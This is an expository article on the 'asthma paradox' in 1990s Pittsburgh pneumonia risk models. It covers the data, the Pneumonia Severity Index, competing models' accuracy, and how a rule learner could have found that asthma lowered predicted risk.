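# The asthma paradox in 1990s pneumonia risk models

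## What were the 1990s pneumonia models meant to decide, and from what data?

The asthma paradox comes from a mid-1990s project in which researchers in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of computer model on the hospital records of pneumonia patients to estimate which patients would die. One program, which searched the records for if-then rules, found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This "asthma rule" runs against medical sense because asthma is itself a disease of the airways. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual account of the case, which is that the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that fewer of them died. A model that rated these patients as low-risk because of their low death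 rate could have led doctors to send them home.

### The admission decision

After diagnosing pneumonia in someone who caught it outside hospital, a doctor must decide whether to admit the patient or treat them at home. Patients at home usually take antibiotics by mouth, while patients in hospital usually get them through a vein. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) cites an estimate that inpatient care costs 18 to 28 times as much as outpatient care. Counts of US patients from the period vary a good deal. *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present* (Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell, 1995) gave three million cases a year, with 900,000 hospital stays, 100,000 of which ended in death. The federal Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) gave four million cases and 600,000 stays. The same agency, by then renamed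 AHRQ (2004), put the yearly bill at about $10 billion, with 92 percent of it spent on patients in hospital.

Hospital admission and home treatment can both harm a pneumonia patient. A patient who gets worse at home is far from the staff and equipment that might save them. But hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems, and Caruana and colleagues argued in 2015 that low-risk patients are safer at home.

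Doctors in the 1990s seem to have leaned towards admitting pneumonia patients, partly because they overestimated the risk of death. Fine, Hough and colleagues (1997), in *The hospital admission decision for patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, surveyed practitioners who had decided whether to admit low-risk patients, all with a predicted chance of death below 4 percent. The answers covered 472 patients. Practitioners put the risk of death above 5 percent for 41 percent of the patients they had admitted, compared with 5 percent of those they had sent home. Some patients were admitted for other reasons: low blood oxygen, inability to eat and drink, or having nobody at home to help. Among patients with none of these problems, the odds of admission were still about 18 times higher when the practitioner put the risk above 5 percent, with a wide confidence interval of 6 to 56. The questionnaires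 asked about decisions already made, so practitioners may have given some of the high estimates to justify those decisions after the fact. Even so, the results suggested that doctors could use a better estimate of risk when deciding whom to admit.

Two overlapping groups set out to supply it. The Pneumonia Patient Outcomes Research Team (PORT) was a five-year study at several medical centres, funded by AHCPR and directed by Wishwa Kapoor of the University of Pittsburgh. The Cost-Effective Health-Care project, also at Pittsburgh, brought members of the PORT together with machine-learning researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. The National Science Foundation provided most of its money, under a joint initiative with the Whitaker Foundation on cost-effective care. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995),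 Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues wrote that the project aimed to define a subset of pneumonia patients for whom treatment at home was appropriate and safe. A doctor who was unsure about a patient could then consult the model, which would ideally need only a few findings and be simple enough to work out on paper.

The clinicians in the group also set a safety standard that no more than about 1 percent of the patients a model labelled low risk should die. Around 11 percent of the patients in the project's data died, so a program that predicted survival for everybody would be right 89 percent of the time but useless for deciding whom to admit. The clinicians wanted to identify the largest possible group of patients in which almost nobody died.

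### The MedisGroups records

The main data came from MediQual, a company that compared hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were. Its trained staff read patients' charts and coded what they found, but the data were not collected to guide admission decisions. MediQual's 1989 MedisGroups Comparative Hospital Database covered 772,000 patients at 78 hospitals in 23 US states, from July 1987 to December 1988, with more than 250 possible findings for each patient.

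*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes how the team selected patients from this data. They kept patients aged 18 or over who had pneumonia as their principal diagnosis on admission and came from home or a nursing home. They excluded patients with AIDS or a positive HIV test, whose pneumonia has different causes and outcomes, and those who had been in hospital within the past week or were transferred from another acute hospital. According to Ambrosino and colleagues, 1,008 people had more than one stay for pneumonia in the period, and the team used only their first. That left 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86 percent) died.

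All 14,199 patients were inpatients, so the models could only estimate a patient's risk of death when treated as hospitals treated such patients in 1987 and 1988. The team therefore had to assume that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

From the 250 findings, clinical experts picked 46 variables with a known or suspected link to death from pneumonia (the 1995 paper counts 47). They include age, sex, other illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. One is "has asthma", a yes-or-no variable separate from "has a chronic lung disease" and from wheezing on examination. Another is the number of other diseases, from 0 to 10. The table lists exactly ten diseases above it, including asthma, so a patient's asthma seems to enter the data twice, as its own variable and as part of the count.

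MediQual recorded a zero both when a finding was normal and when the chart did not mention it. Caruana and colleagues found in 2015 that 91 percent of the patients had a heart rate of zero and that none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes most people's heart rates. This coding does little harm for heart rate, since a rate that nobody wrote down was probably normal. It matters more for asthma, because "no asthma" can mean either that the patient did not have it or that nobody wrote it down. Patients who arrived too confused to give a history could easily have been counted as non-asthmatic, and confused patients die more often. No one can now tell from the data how many such cases there were.

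The timing of the data is another weakness. A tool for the admission decision should use only what the doctor knows at that moment, but the database held the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours in hospital. The team's papers differ on how much this matters. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that an emergency doctor would typically have all the chosen findings available. Caruana and colleagues, using the same database in the same year, counted 30 basic measurements available before admission and 35 laboratory results that would come only afterwards.

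The team counted a patient as dead only if they died, from any cause, in the hospital that admitted them and within the first 60 days. Patients who were discharged, transferred, or still alive in hospital after 60 days counted as survivors. Someone who went home and died the next week therefore counted as a survivor, as did someone who died after a transfer to another hospital. This outcome is narrower than what a doctor deciding on home treatment would want to know.

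The researchers knew they also needed data on outpatients, and the PORT was collecting it. Between October 1991 and March 1994 it enrolled 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some at home, at five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia. Cooper and colleagues used this second dataset for their 2005 study. It is much smaller than the first but has far more detail on each patient, with 158 clinical variables and outcomes at 30 days whether or not the patient was still in hospital.

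### The Pneumonia Severity Index

The best-known product of this work is a scoring system now called the Pneumonia Severity Index, which a doctor can add up by hand. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) derived it from the same 14,199 inpatients and checked it on 38,039 other inpatients and the 2,287 PORT patients. The index sorts patients into five classes by their risk of dying within 30 days. A short check of age, other illnesses and physical signs identifies the lowest-risk class, and everyone else gets a point score.

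AHCPR's *Research Findings for Clinicians* (1997) prints the full table of points. A man starts with his age in years, and a woman with her age minus 10. Cancer adds 30 points, liver disease adds 20, and heart failure, kidney disease and disease of the brain's blood vessels add 10 each. Abnormal signs and test results add between 10 and 30 points each. A 70-year-old woman with heart failure who is breathing 30 times a minute scores 60 for age and sex, 10 for heart failure and 20 for her breathing. Her total of 90 is the highest score that still counts as low risk. A man of the same age with the same findings scores 100, which puts him at moderate risk. Doctors still use these cut-offs. MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* recommends outpatient treatment up to 90 points and admission above that, with exceptions for patients who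 are frail or isolated.

The table does not include asthma or any other chronic lung disease, so the woman in the example would still score 90 if she also had asthma. Because the index neither lowers nor raises the estimated risk for asthma, doctors have to judge its effect themselves.

AHCPR reported a projection, based on the PORT patients, that doctors using the index could have treated at home 26 to 31 percent of the patients they hospitalized, and kept another 13 to 19 percent in the hospital only briefly for observation. The agency added that a firm recommendation would have to wait for prospective trials.

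### How a model turns a record into a risk

The machine-learning side of the project used the same records with a wider range of methods, and the 1997 comparison included eight of them. All eight start from a table with one row per patient. Each column that describes the patient is a feature, such as age or "has asthma", and one further column holds the outcome. (Ambrosino and colleagues use "feature" to mean a variable together with a value, such as "age greater than 80".) The team split the rows at random, about 70 to 30, into a training set of 9,847 patients for building the models and a test set of 4,352 for judging them. The split guards against a model that has merely memorized its training cases, but not against peculiarities of the whole database, because both sets reflect the same hospitals, coding and habits of care.

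Logistic regression was the standard statistical method, and the team used it as the reference. It gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$$

Here $p$ is the chance of death, the $x$'s are the patient's features and the $\beta$'s are the weights, which a computer chooses to fit the training data. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the patient dies divided by the chance that the patient lives. A 50 percent risk gives log-odds of 0, and the average risk in these data, 10.86 percent, gives about −2.1. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which takes a patient of average risk from 11 percent to about 25 percent and a patient at 50 percent to about 73 percent. For a yes-or-no feature like asthma, coded 1 or 0, the weight is the amount the model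 adds to the log-odds of patients who have it. A negative weight lowers the predicted risk, and anyone can see it in the list of weights.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a smooth curve. The network in the 1997 study had 63 inputs (the 46 variables, 17 of which appeared both as a number and as a category), eight units in the middle and one output for the risk of death. Training went through the patients 20,000 times, adjusting the some 600 weights to bring the output closer to the actual outcomes, and took about a day on a workstation of the time. Because each input passes through all eight middle units, no single weight represents the effect of asthma. Cooper and colleagues already counted it as a weakness in 1997 that a trained network was hard to inspect and that medical knowledge missing from the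 data was hard to add.

As Caruana and colleagues pointed out in 1995, a model can find the safest patients by ranking them correctly by risk, even if its individual probabilities are wrong. Researchers can then take, say, the 20 percent with the lowest predicted risk and count the deaths among them. If 30 of 2,000 such patients die, the error rate is 1.5 percent. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, halving every patient's predicted risk would not change it.

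## How accurate were the competing models?

The Pittsburgh group published two comparisons that help show how much accuracy the researchers gave up when, in the usual account of the asthma case, they chose a model they could read over a very accurate neural network. In 1997, the group's eight models were almost equally accurate. In 2005, a neural network ranked first of eleven models, but its lead over five of the others, including a set of 35 readable rules, was small enough that it could be due to chance.

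### The 1997 comparison

All eight models in the 1997 study learned from the same 9,847 inpatients. They included logistic regression, the neural network and the rule learner. A nearest-neighbour method found the 400 training patients most similar to a new patient and used their death rate as that patient's risk. A "simple Bayes" model combined the evidence from each finding as if the findings were unrelated among patients with the same outcome. A "hierarchical mixture of experts" sorted patients into four overlapping groups, each with its own death rate. The remaining two used belief networks, which are diagrams of the direct dependencies between variables, to cut the 46 variables to nine in one model and six in the other.

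Cooper and colleagues judged each model by a curve relating its error rate to the share of all patients it predicted to survive. They counted every patient with a predicted risk below a chosen cut-off as a predicted survivor, and the error rate was the share of these predicted survivors who died. Raising the cut-off puts more patients in this low-risk group and usually more deaths too. A model that chose its survivors at random would have an error rate of about 11 percent at any cut-off.

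The team compared the models at six points, from 10 to 60 percent of patients predicted to survive. Across that range, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. With about 30 percent predicted to survive, all the error rates were below 1.5 percent. At the 10 percent point, seven of the models each picked out about 435 patients, of whom no more than two died. The six-variable model could not pick out such a small group, apparently because it left out age.

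Thirty percent of the 4,352-patient test set is about 1,300 patients, so an error rate of 1.5 percent means about 20 deaths, and a few more or fewer by chance could change the models' ranking. None of the other seven models differed significantly from logistic regression at any point. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a future study would need between 27,419 and 2,588,132 patients, with a mean of about 450,000, to confirm the small differences they had seen between logistic regression and each of the other models.

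Logistic regression may have had a slight unfair advantage in this comparison. Its developers had chosen its candidate variables using all 14,199 patients, including those in the test set. The simple Bayes and mixture-of-experts models reused the same variables. Cooper and colleagues noted this possible bias themselves.

A difference of less than one percentage point can still matter to a hospital. The team retrained the neural network and the nearest-neighbour method on many other random splits of the data and averaged the results. The network had an error rate of 0.9 percent when it predicted that 30 percent of patients would survive, while the nearest-neighbour method had the same error rate when it predicted survival for only 20 percent. Under the clinicians' standard of about 1 percent, the network could have labelled an extra tenth of all patients as low risk. The team did not do this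 for logistic regression or the rules, so the study does not show whether the network had a similar advantage over them.

The models differed far more in size than in accuracy. The nine-variable logistic regression had ten parameters, making it small enough to compute by hand. The neural network had about 600 parameters, and the nearest-neighbour method stored the whole training set of 620,362 numbers. The rule learner's models were only loosely readable because each contained between 90 and 427 rules.

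### Rankprop

Meanwhile, some members of the group were trying to make neural networks more accurate by changing the training targets. The standard method uses a target of 0 for patients who lived and 1 for those who died. But two patients with nearly identical findings can have opposite outcomes, so the network has to fit similar inputs to very different targets. It would learn the probability of death if it had unlimited data, but it tends to overfit individual cases when data is limited.

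*Learning From Imbalanced Data* (Caruana, 2000) described a further problem with rare outcomes. Because most patients survive, the network can reduce its total error most easily by pushing the predictions for all survivors towards zero, including those who were gravely ill. Much of what it learns this way does not help it distinguish patients who die from those who live.

Rankprop, which Caruana and colleagues introduced in 1995, replaces the 0s and 1s with positions in a ranking. Suppose there are 1,000 training patients, of whom 110 died:

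1. The program ranks all the survivors below all the patients who died and turns the ranks into targets between 0 and 1. The 890 survivors are tied, so each gets the middle of their range, about 0.45. Each of the 110 who died gets about 0.95.
2. The network trains on these targets for one pass through the data.
3. The program ranks the patients again. Survivors still come below those who died, but the network's own predictions now break the ties. A survivor with a high predicted risk moves up towards 0.89, and one with a low predicted risk moves down towards 0.
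4. The network trains for another pass on the new targets, and the cycle repeats.

A survivor who looked very ill no longer has the same target as one who was never in danger, and patients with similar findings tend to have similar targets. The researchers scaled the targets to between 0.25 and 0.75. The output is only a ranking, which is enough for the task. The procedure is a bit circular, since the network helps to set its own targets, and Caruana and colleagues did not know under what conditions it would converge.

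### Multitask learning

The same 1995 paper combined Rankprop with a way to learn from laboratory results that arrive only after admission. A model meant to guide admission cannot use these results as inputs, but the MedisGroups database held them for past patients, so the researchers made them extra outputs. During training, the network had to predict both the patient's risk and these laboratory results from the 30 basic measurements. All the outputs share the network's middle layer, so if the network finds a combination of early measurements that helps predict the white blood cell count, for example, the risk output can use it too. After training, users ignore the laboratory predictions.

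This can help because survival is a crude measure of how ill someone was. Some high-risk patients survive and some low-risk patients die, while a blood test gives a more graded measure. To test whether the information in the extra targets caused the improvement, Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, shuffled those targets among the training patients, so that the network had the same number of outputs but each patient had someone else's results. The network then did about as well as one trained on the main task alone.

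For these experiments the researchers deliberately used small training sets, with 1,000 patients to adjust the weights and 1,000 more to decide when to stop training. They tested each network on the remaining patients, roughly 12,000, and averaged the results of ten runs. The table gives the death rate among the patients each kind of network ranked safest.

| Share of patients ranked as safest | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
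|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.40% | 1.90% | 2.52% | 3.40% | 4.21% |
| Rankprop | 0.83% | 1.44% | 2.10% | 2.89% | 3.86% |
| Rankprop with multitask learning | 0.74% | 1.27% | 1.97% | 2.69% | 3.64% |

Together, rankprop and multitask learning cut the error rate by nearly half for the safest 10 percent of patients and by about an eighth for the safest 50 percent. Rankprop accounted for most of the reduction. The further gain from multitask learning was statistically significant only when the group included at least the safest 30 percent of patients.

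These are large improvements over a network trained on the same data, but the plain network in the 1997 comparison did better. Its average error rate at the 30 percent point was 0.9 percent, less than half the 1.97 percent in the table. It was trained on almost ten times as many patients and had laboratory results as inputs. The additional patients and laboratory results probably improved accuracy more than either technique did, although a doctor deciding on admission would not always have had those results.

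### The 2005 study

Cooper and colleagues combined the two techniques in 2005, using the 2,287 PORT patients. They also changed the predicted outcome to a "dire outcome", which meant any of the following: death within 30 days; a first admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, respiratory or cardiac arrest, or shock; or one of a long list of severe complications, including heart attack, stroke and coma. Of the 686 patients in the test set, 79 (11.5 percent) had a dire outcome, and 34 of those died.

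The broader 2005 definition matters for a condition like asthma because good treatment is less likely to obscure how much danger the patient was in. If intensive care rescues a patient from respiratory failure, a count of deaths treats the case only as a success, while the 2005 definition counts it as a dire outcome.

The team trained eleven models on the other 1,601 patients. Three were simple Bayes models, and four were similar models that added a hidden grouping of patients. The others were the rule learner, logistic regression, a standard neural network, and a neural network with Rankprop and multitask learning. Each neural model averaged the predictions of ten separate networks.

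The multitask network had more than two dozen extra targets, including the length and cost of the hospital stay, the number of complications of various kinds, and the number of days before the patient resumed household tasks. Such targets might help because, for example, a patient who came close to a dire outcome and recovered has the same recorded outcome as a mild case, but probably spent longer in hospital. Length of stay is an imperfect guide to illness, since it also depends on doctors' habits, excludes outpatients, and is short for patients who die quickly.

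The table shows how the AUCs of five of the models changed as the team gave them more training patients.

| Model | 400 patients | 800 | 1,200 | 1,601 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with Rankprop and multitask learning | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Standard neural network | 0.829 | 0.834 | 0.848 | 0.854 |
| Simple Bayes, with continuous variables | 0.833 | 0.815 | 0.850 | 0.854 |
| Rule learner | 0.814 | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.851 |
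| Logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.829 | 0.828 | 0.774 |

With all 1,601 patients, the multitask network had the highest AUC, 0.863. Five models were significantly worse, with logistic regression last at 0.774. The other five, including the rule learner at 0.851 and the standard neural network, were not significantly different from the multitask network, so the study does not show that Rankprop and multitask learning improved accuracy with this much data. They seem to have helped most when data were scarce. With only 100 training patients, the multitask network reached 0.830 and the standard network 0.726, but a simple Bayes model also did well, at 0.831.

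Logistic regression's AUC fell from 0.829 with 800 patients to 0.774 with twice as many, though more data should help or at least do no harm. Cooper and colleagues suspected the way they had selected the variables, of which the final model contained 102. If dire outcomes were as common in the training set as in the test set, the model had about 184 to learn from, fewer than two per variable, so it could easily have fit coincidences. The team had also changed some of the software's settings between one training size and another, and recoded some variables for the largest. The 0.774 therefore reflects this particular model more than what logistic regression could do with the data.

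### The estimated saving

Cooper and colleagues then estimated how much hospital admissions might fall if doctors followed the best network's recommendations. They chose a cut-off that kept dire outcomes close to 1 percent among the patients recommended for home treatment. At that cut-off, the network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of them (1.3 percent) had a dire outcome. The doctors had treated 280 at home, and five of those (1.8 percent) had a dire outcome. Following the network's recommendations would have lowered the admission rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 59.2 to 42.6 percent.

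The team applied this difference to the 1,256,000 visits that pneumonia patients made to US emergency departments each year. An inpatient cost an estimated $7,517 in 1994 and an outpatient at most $421, so:

$$1{,}256{,}000 \times 0.166 \times (\$7{,}517 - \$421) \approx \$1.479 \text{ billion a year}$$

That is about a sixth of the nearly $9 billion the country spent each year on hospital care for these patients. Each percentage point of admissions avoided would save about $89 million, so the authors argued that even small gains in accuracy were worth pursuing.

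The team called the estimate preliminary, and it rests on the generous assumptions that doctors everywhere would follow the advice, that the model would cost almost nothing to run, and that patients moved from hospital to home would do just as well there. All the savings come from moving these patients. Of the 394 patients whom the network would have sent home, doctors had put 132 in hospital, and the paper's counts imply that three of those 132 (2.3 percent) had a dire outcome despite hospital care. Among the 262 whom both the doctors and the network would have treated at home, two (0.8 percent) had a dire outcome. These counts are tiny, but they suggest that the doctors had some reason to keep the 132 in hospital. The team also chose the cut-off using the outcomes of the same 686 patients, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

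The $1.479 billion figure compares the network with doctors' actual decisions. Cooper and colleagues did not repeat the calculation for the rule learner or any other model, so the figure also doesn't show what choosing a readable model would cost. Some of the other ten models might have saved nearly as much.

### Did the neural networks win by a wide margin?

Later accounts describe a larger lead for the networks than these studies support. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that neural networks beat traditional methods such as logistic regression by a "wide margin" on one of the pneumonia datasets, 0.86 to 0.77. In his 2017 talk slides, *Transparent ML*, Caruana also named multitask neural networks as the most accurate method in the 1990s study.

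The two AUCs match the 2005 results with the full training set, where the multitask network came first. But its lead was wide only over the logistic regression trained on that full set, which had just got worse with more data. The gap between the two models was 0.033 with 800 training patients and 0.038 with 1,200. With all 1,601, the network led the rule learner by 0.012. The rule learner's model had 35 rules and used 22 variables, so a doctor could have read all of it. The network may really have been a little better, but a test set with 79 dire outcomes is too small to show it.

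According to the 2015 paper, the networks' AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on the larger MedisGroups dataset. This figure is hard to check because the table cited for it has no row for a neural network and the 1997 comparison did not include AUCs. In 1997, the network came closest to a statistically significant advantage over the rules at the 20 percent point, where the p-value was 0.06. Only two of the roughly 870 patients in the network's low-risk group had died, and Cooper and colleagues warned that their test might be unreliable with so few deaths.

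More recent work does not show a clear general advantage for neural networks on this kind of data either. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, compared networks with additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature and so remain fairly easy to read. It pooled 111 AUC results from 37 papers and found that neither type performed better overall. In older studies, networks did slightly better on large datasets and additive models did slightly better on small ones.

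In *The pneumonia severity index* (2021), Wang, Willis and Yih compared nine methods on 34,720 patient records from US hospitals. The results depended on how they handled patients whose blood acidity had never been tested. When they filled the gaps with the average value, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) had the highest AUC at 0.81, while a small neural network reached 0.78 and logistic regression 0.76. When they instead recorded only whether the blood was known to be too acidic, logistic regression and the neural network tied for first at 0.80, and the random forest fell to 0.78.

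## How did a rule learner find that asthma lowers risk, and how well is this documented?

The Pittsburgh team could read the rule learner's output one rule at a time, and by Caruana's account they found the asthma rule this way. The program was quite likely to produce such a rule if asthmatics in the data did die less often than other patients. But the project's main papers of 1995, 1997 and 2005 do not report the rule. The printed evidence comes from Caruana and his co-authors, who published it about twenty years later.

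### How the program searched for rules

The rule learner (RL) came from the Intelligent Systems Laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh. Ambrosino and colleagues gave two examples of its if-then rules in 1995. One labels patients low risk if they are younger than 23 and their blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5. The other labels patients high risk if their systolic blood pressure is below 60. A rule could also use asthma as a condition, alone or with other features.

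RL searched from general rules to specific ones. A general rule, such as "if the patient has asthma, predict survival", has few conditions and covers many patients. Adding a condition, such as an age limit, makes the rule more specific, so it covers fewer patients. RL kept a rule if its strength was above a set threshold and it covered at least one patient whom no earlier rule covered. Neither test depended on medical plausibility, so RL could keep a rule that a doctor would find absurd.

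RL measured a rule's strength with a "certainty factor". Cooper and colleagues printed the formula for a later version of the program in 2005:

$$\text{CF} = \frac{TP + 1}{TP + FP + k}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of training patients for whom the rule's prediction was right, $FP$ is the number for whom it was wrong, and $k$ is the number of possible outcomes, which is 2 for survival and death. The added 1 and $k$ keep rules that cover very few patients from scoring too high. For example, a rule that covers one patient and predicts that outcome correctly scores 2/3 instead of 1.

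Some invented numbers show how an asthma rule would do. Suppose that 600 of the 9,847 training patients had asthma and that 570 of them survived. The rule "if asthma, predict survival" is then right 570 times and wrong 30 times:

$$\frac{570 + 1}{570 + 30 + 2} = \frac{571}{602} \approx 0.949$$

The training set had 8,756 survivors and 1,091 deaths, so a rule predicting that everyone survives would score 8,757/9,849, or 0.889. A rule predicting survival from a feature unrelated to death would score about the same. Only the amount by which the asthma rule's score exceeds 0.889 suggests that asthmatics did better than other patients.

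The 1997 version of RL allowed for this by making its certainty factor also depend on how common each outcome was in the training data, though Cooper and colleagues did not give the formula. One simple correction, used here only as an illustration, is to weight the data as if survivors and deaths were equally common. The 600 invented asthmatics account for 6.51 percent of survivors and 2.75 percent of deaths. With this weighting, the asthma rule would score 6.51/(6.51 + 2.75), or about 0.70, and an irrelevant feature would score 0.50.

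In 1997 the team ran RL with thresholds of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 and pooled the results into 738 rules. The invented asthma rule would pass all but the 0.95 threshold under the 2005 formula, and only the 0.60 threshold under the illustrative correction. It would be included in the pooled rules either way, so a moderate difference in death rates could have been enough to produce an asthma rule.

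### From 738 rules to a model

A second program, the Optimizer (OP), chose which rules to keep. It needed to know how bad each kind of mistake was. A model can label a patient low risk who then dies, or label a patient high risk who then survives. The team gave OP a cost ratio between these mistakes. At a ratio of 30, one death in the low-risk group counts as much as 30 survivors in the high-risk group. OP then worked as follows:

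1. It rated every rule by its costs and its record on the training patients, and put the best rule at the top of a list.
2. It rated the remaining rules again, giving more weight to patients whom the listed rules got wrong, and added the best of them to the list. It repeated this step to put the rules in order.
3. It tested the empty list, then the first rule alone, then the first two rules, and so on. It kept whichever set had the lowest total cost on the training patients.

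Many patients matched several rules that disagreed. For these patients, OP added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the side with the larger sum. If the sums were tied or no rule matched, the model predicted death. The team chose this default because predicting death for everyone carried a smaller total penalty for errors than predicting survival for everyone. At a ratio of 30, the penalty across the training patients would be 8,756 for predicting death and 30 × 1,091, or 32,730, for predicting survival.

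Each cost ratio produced a separate model. The table shows how four of the models from 1995 did on the 4,352 test patients.

| Cost ratio | Patients labelled low risk | Deaths among them | Correct predictions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 9.8% | 89.9% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 3.0% | 73.6% |
| 30 | 34.9% | 1.0% | 44.6% |
| 80 | 6.6% | 0.3% | 16.9% |

At a ratio of 30, the model labelled 1,521 patients low risk and 15 of them died, which met the clinicians' standard of about 1 percent. It misclassified more than half of all patients, mostly because it put 2,395 survivors in the high-risk group. These errors were less serious, because a survivor wrongly labelled high risk would only have stayed in hospital.

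In a model like this, rules that predict death could outvote an asthma rule, for example when an asthmatic has very low blood pressure. The asthma rule would make the most difference for asthmatics who matched no other rule, because the model would otherwise have put them in the high-risk group by default.

An asthma rule could have been on the list of 738 candidates without reaching a final model that anyone would have used on patients, and it is not clear from Caruana's accounts how far it got. In the invented counts, 30 of the 600 asthmatics died. With a ratio of 30, labelling all 600 low risk would give a penalty of 30 × 30, or 900, while leaving them to the default would give only 570. On its own, the rule lowers the penalty only at ratios below 19. It could still be useful alongside other rules that picked out the sickest asthmatics, and the real counts may have been more favourable.

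### Why other models would tend to learn the same pattern

If asthmatics in the training data died less often, other methods would tend to reflect this too, because they all fit the same outcomes. For logistic regression there is an exact result. When a standard logistic regression includes a yes-or-no variable for asthma, its best-fitting weights satisfy

$$\sum_{\text{asthmatics}} p_i = \text{number of asthmatics who died}$$

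where $p_i$ is the predicted chance of death for patient $i$. With the invented counts, the predicted risks of the 600 asthmatics must add up to 30, an average of 5 percent. The model has to reproduce the low death rate whatever other variables it contains.

This does not settle the weight on asthma itself. If asthma were the only variable, its weight would be the difference between the log-odds of death in the two groups:

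$$\ln\frac{30}{570} - \ln\frac{1{,}061}{8{,}186} \approx -2.94 + 2.04 = -0.90$$

That would give asthmatics about 0.4 times the odds of death of other patients. Once the model includes age and other variables, the asthma weight reflects only the difference in risk that those variables don't explain. If the asthmatics were mostly young, their age would account for some of their low death rate, and the asthma weight could shrink to zero or become positive. A rule with asthma as its only condition does not separate the effects of asthma and age, because it compares asthmatics of all ages with all other patients.

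Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the project's logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and that researchers could easily have corrected the negative weight. This is hard to check against the papers of the time. The logistic regression in the 1997 comparison kept 20 of the 46 variables, and Cooper and colleagues referred readers to an earlier paper by Fine's team for its weights. The Pneumonia Severity Index, based on the same patients, gives no points for asthma. This is consistent with a regression that never included asthma or one from which somebody had removed it.

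Training pushes a neural network in the same direction, though without an exact constraint like the one above. The 1997 network learned by reducing the squared difference between its output and the actual outcome. For any group of patients, the best single prediction by this measure is the share who died. Predicting 5 percent for each of the 600 invented asthmatics, instead of the overall 11.1 percent, reduces the total squared error by about 2.2. That is only about 0.2 percent of the total error the network would have if it gave every training patient the average risk, which is about 970.

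The network had asthma among its inputs and trained for a long time, so it probably learned at least some of the pattern. But it could have rated asthmatics as low-risk because of their age and test results, making little use of the asthma input. A researcher could have tested this by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and comparing the predictions. This test works on any model, readable or not, as long as someone already suspects the variable.

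Caruana and colleagues did not report such a test. They reasoned in 2015 that if the rule-based system had learned the rule, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". Caruana put it less strongly in 2017. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a conference talk, Caruana wrote that the team was "pretty sure", and in the August slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, only that the network "probably did, too". "Probably" seems about right, because the team saw the pattern in the rules and inferred that it was also in the network.

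### What the project's papers record

In 1995, Ambrosino and colleagues listed asthma among the variables available to RL, but the only rules they printed were the two examples about age and blood pressure. They were presenting a method and wrote that they had purposely not emphasized the rule-based system's results, so the absence of the asthma rule from their paper is only weak evidence that RL did not learn it.

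The 1997 paper provides slightly more evidence. Cooper and colleagues built six rule-based models, which used between 35 and 44 of the 46 variables, with an average of 41. Because the models left out so few variables, asthma probably appeared in at least some of them. But the team did not print the rules, and its table of the variables in each model omits the rule learner because each of the six rule sets used different variables. Even if all six included asthma, this would not show whether the rules linked it with survival or with death.

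Caruana and colleagues had already published the general idea behind the doctors' explanation. They opened their 1995 paper on Rankprop by noting that doctors base treatment on their assessment of risk and give high-risk patients "more and faster attention". The passage is about high-risk patients in general, not asthmatics.

The 2005 paper is more informative because Cooper and colleagues named the variables in their rule set and defined them in an appendix. The two available asthma variables recorded whether the patient had asthma and whether it had put them in intensive care in the past year. Neither was among the 22 variables in the 35 rules, the 102 in the logistic regression, or the 46 in a simple Bayes model that also selected its own variables. The rules did use the patient's number of other illnesses, which may have included asthma, but the appendix does not list which illnesses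 counted.

This does not contradict the asthma rule. The 2005 models learned from 1,601 patients instead of 9,847, some of those patients had been treated at home, and the predicted outcome included emergencies as well as death. Any of these differences could have hidden a pattern visible in the earlier data. The 2005 result does make it unlikely that the asthma rule came from the PORT patients. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 only that RL had learned the rule on "one of the pneumonia datasets". The MedisGroups data are the more likely source, particularly since the new model in the 2015 paper learned the same pattern from them.

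The 2015 paper appears to be the first to state the rule in print. Caruana and colleagues wrote it as a formula in which having asthma implies "LowerRisk" ("LessRisk" in Caruana's 2017 slides). This must be a paraphrase, because RL's rules predicted that a patient would live or die, or in the 1995 wording that a patient was low or high risk, not that a patient was at "lower risk". The difference matters a bit because 89 percent of all patients survived, so a rule predicting that asthmatics survive would not be surprising. The rule is surprising only if it means that asthmatics were more likely to survive than patients without asthma.

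The 2015 paper also does not give the rule's certainty factor, the number of asthmatics or how many of them died, so readers cannot tell from it how strong the rule was. For rule-based learning, it cites the 1995 paper by Ambrosino and colleagues, which describes the method but does not include the asthma rule.

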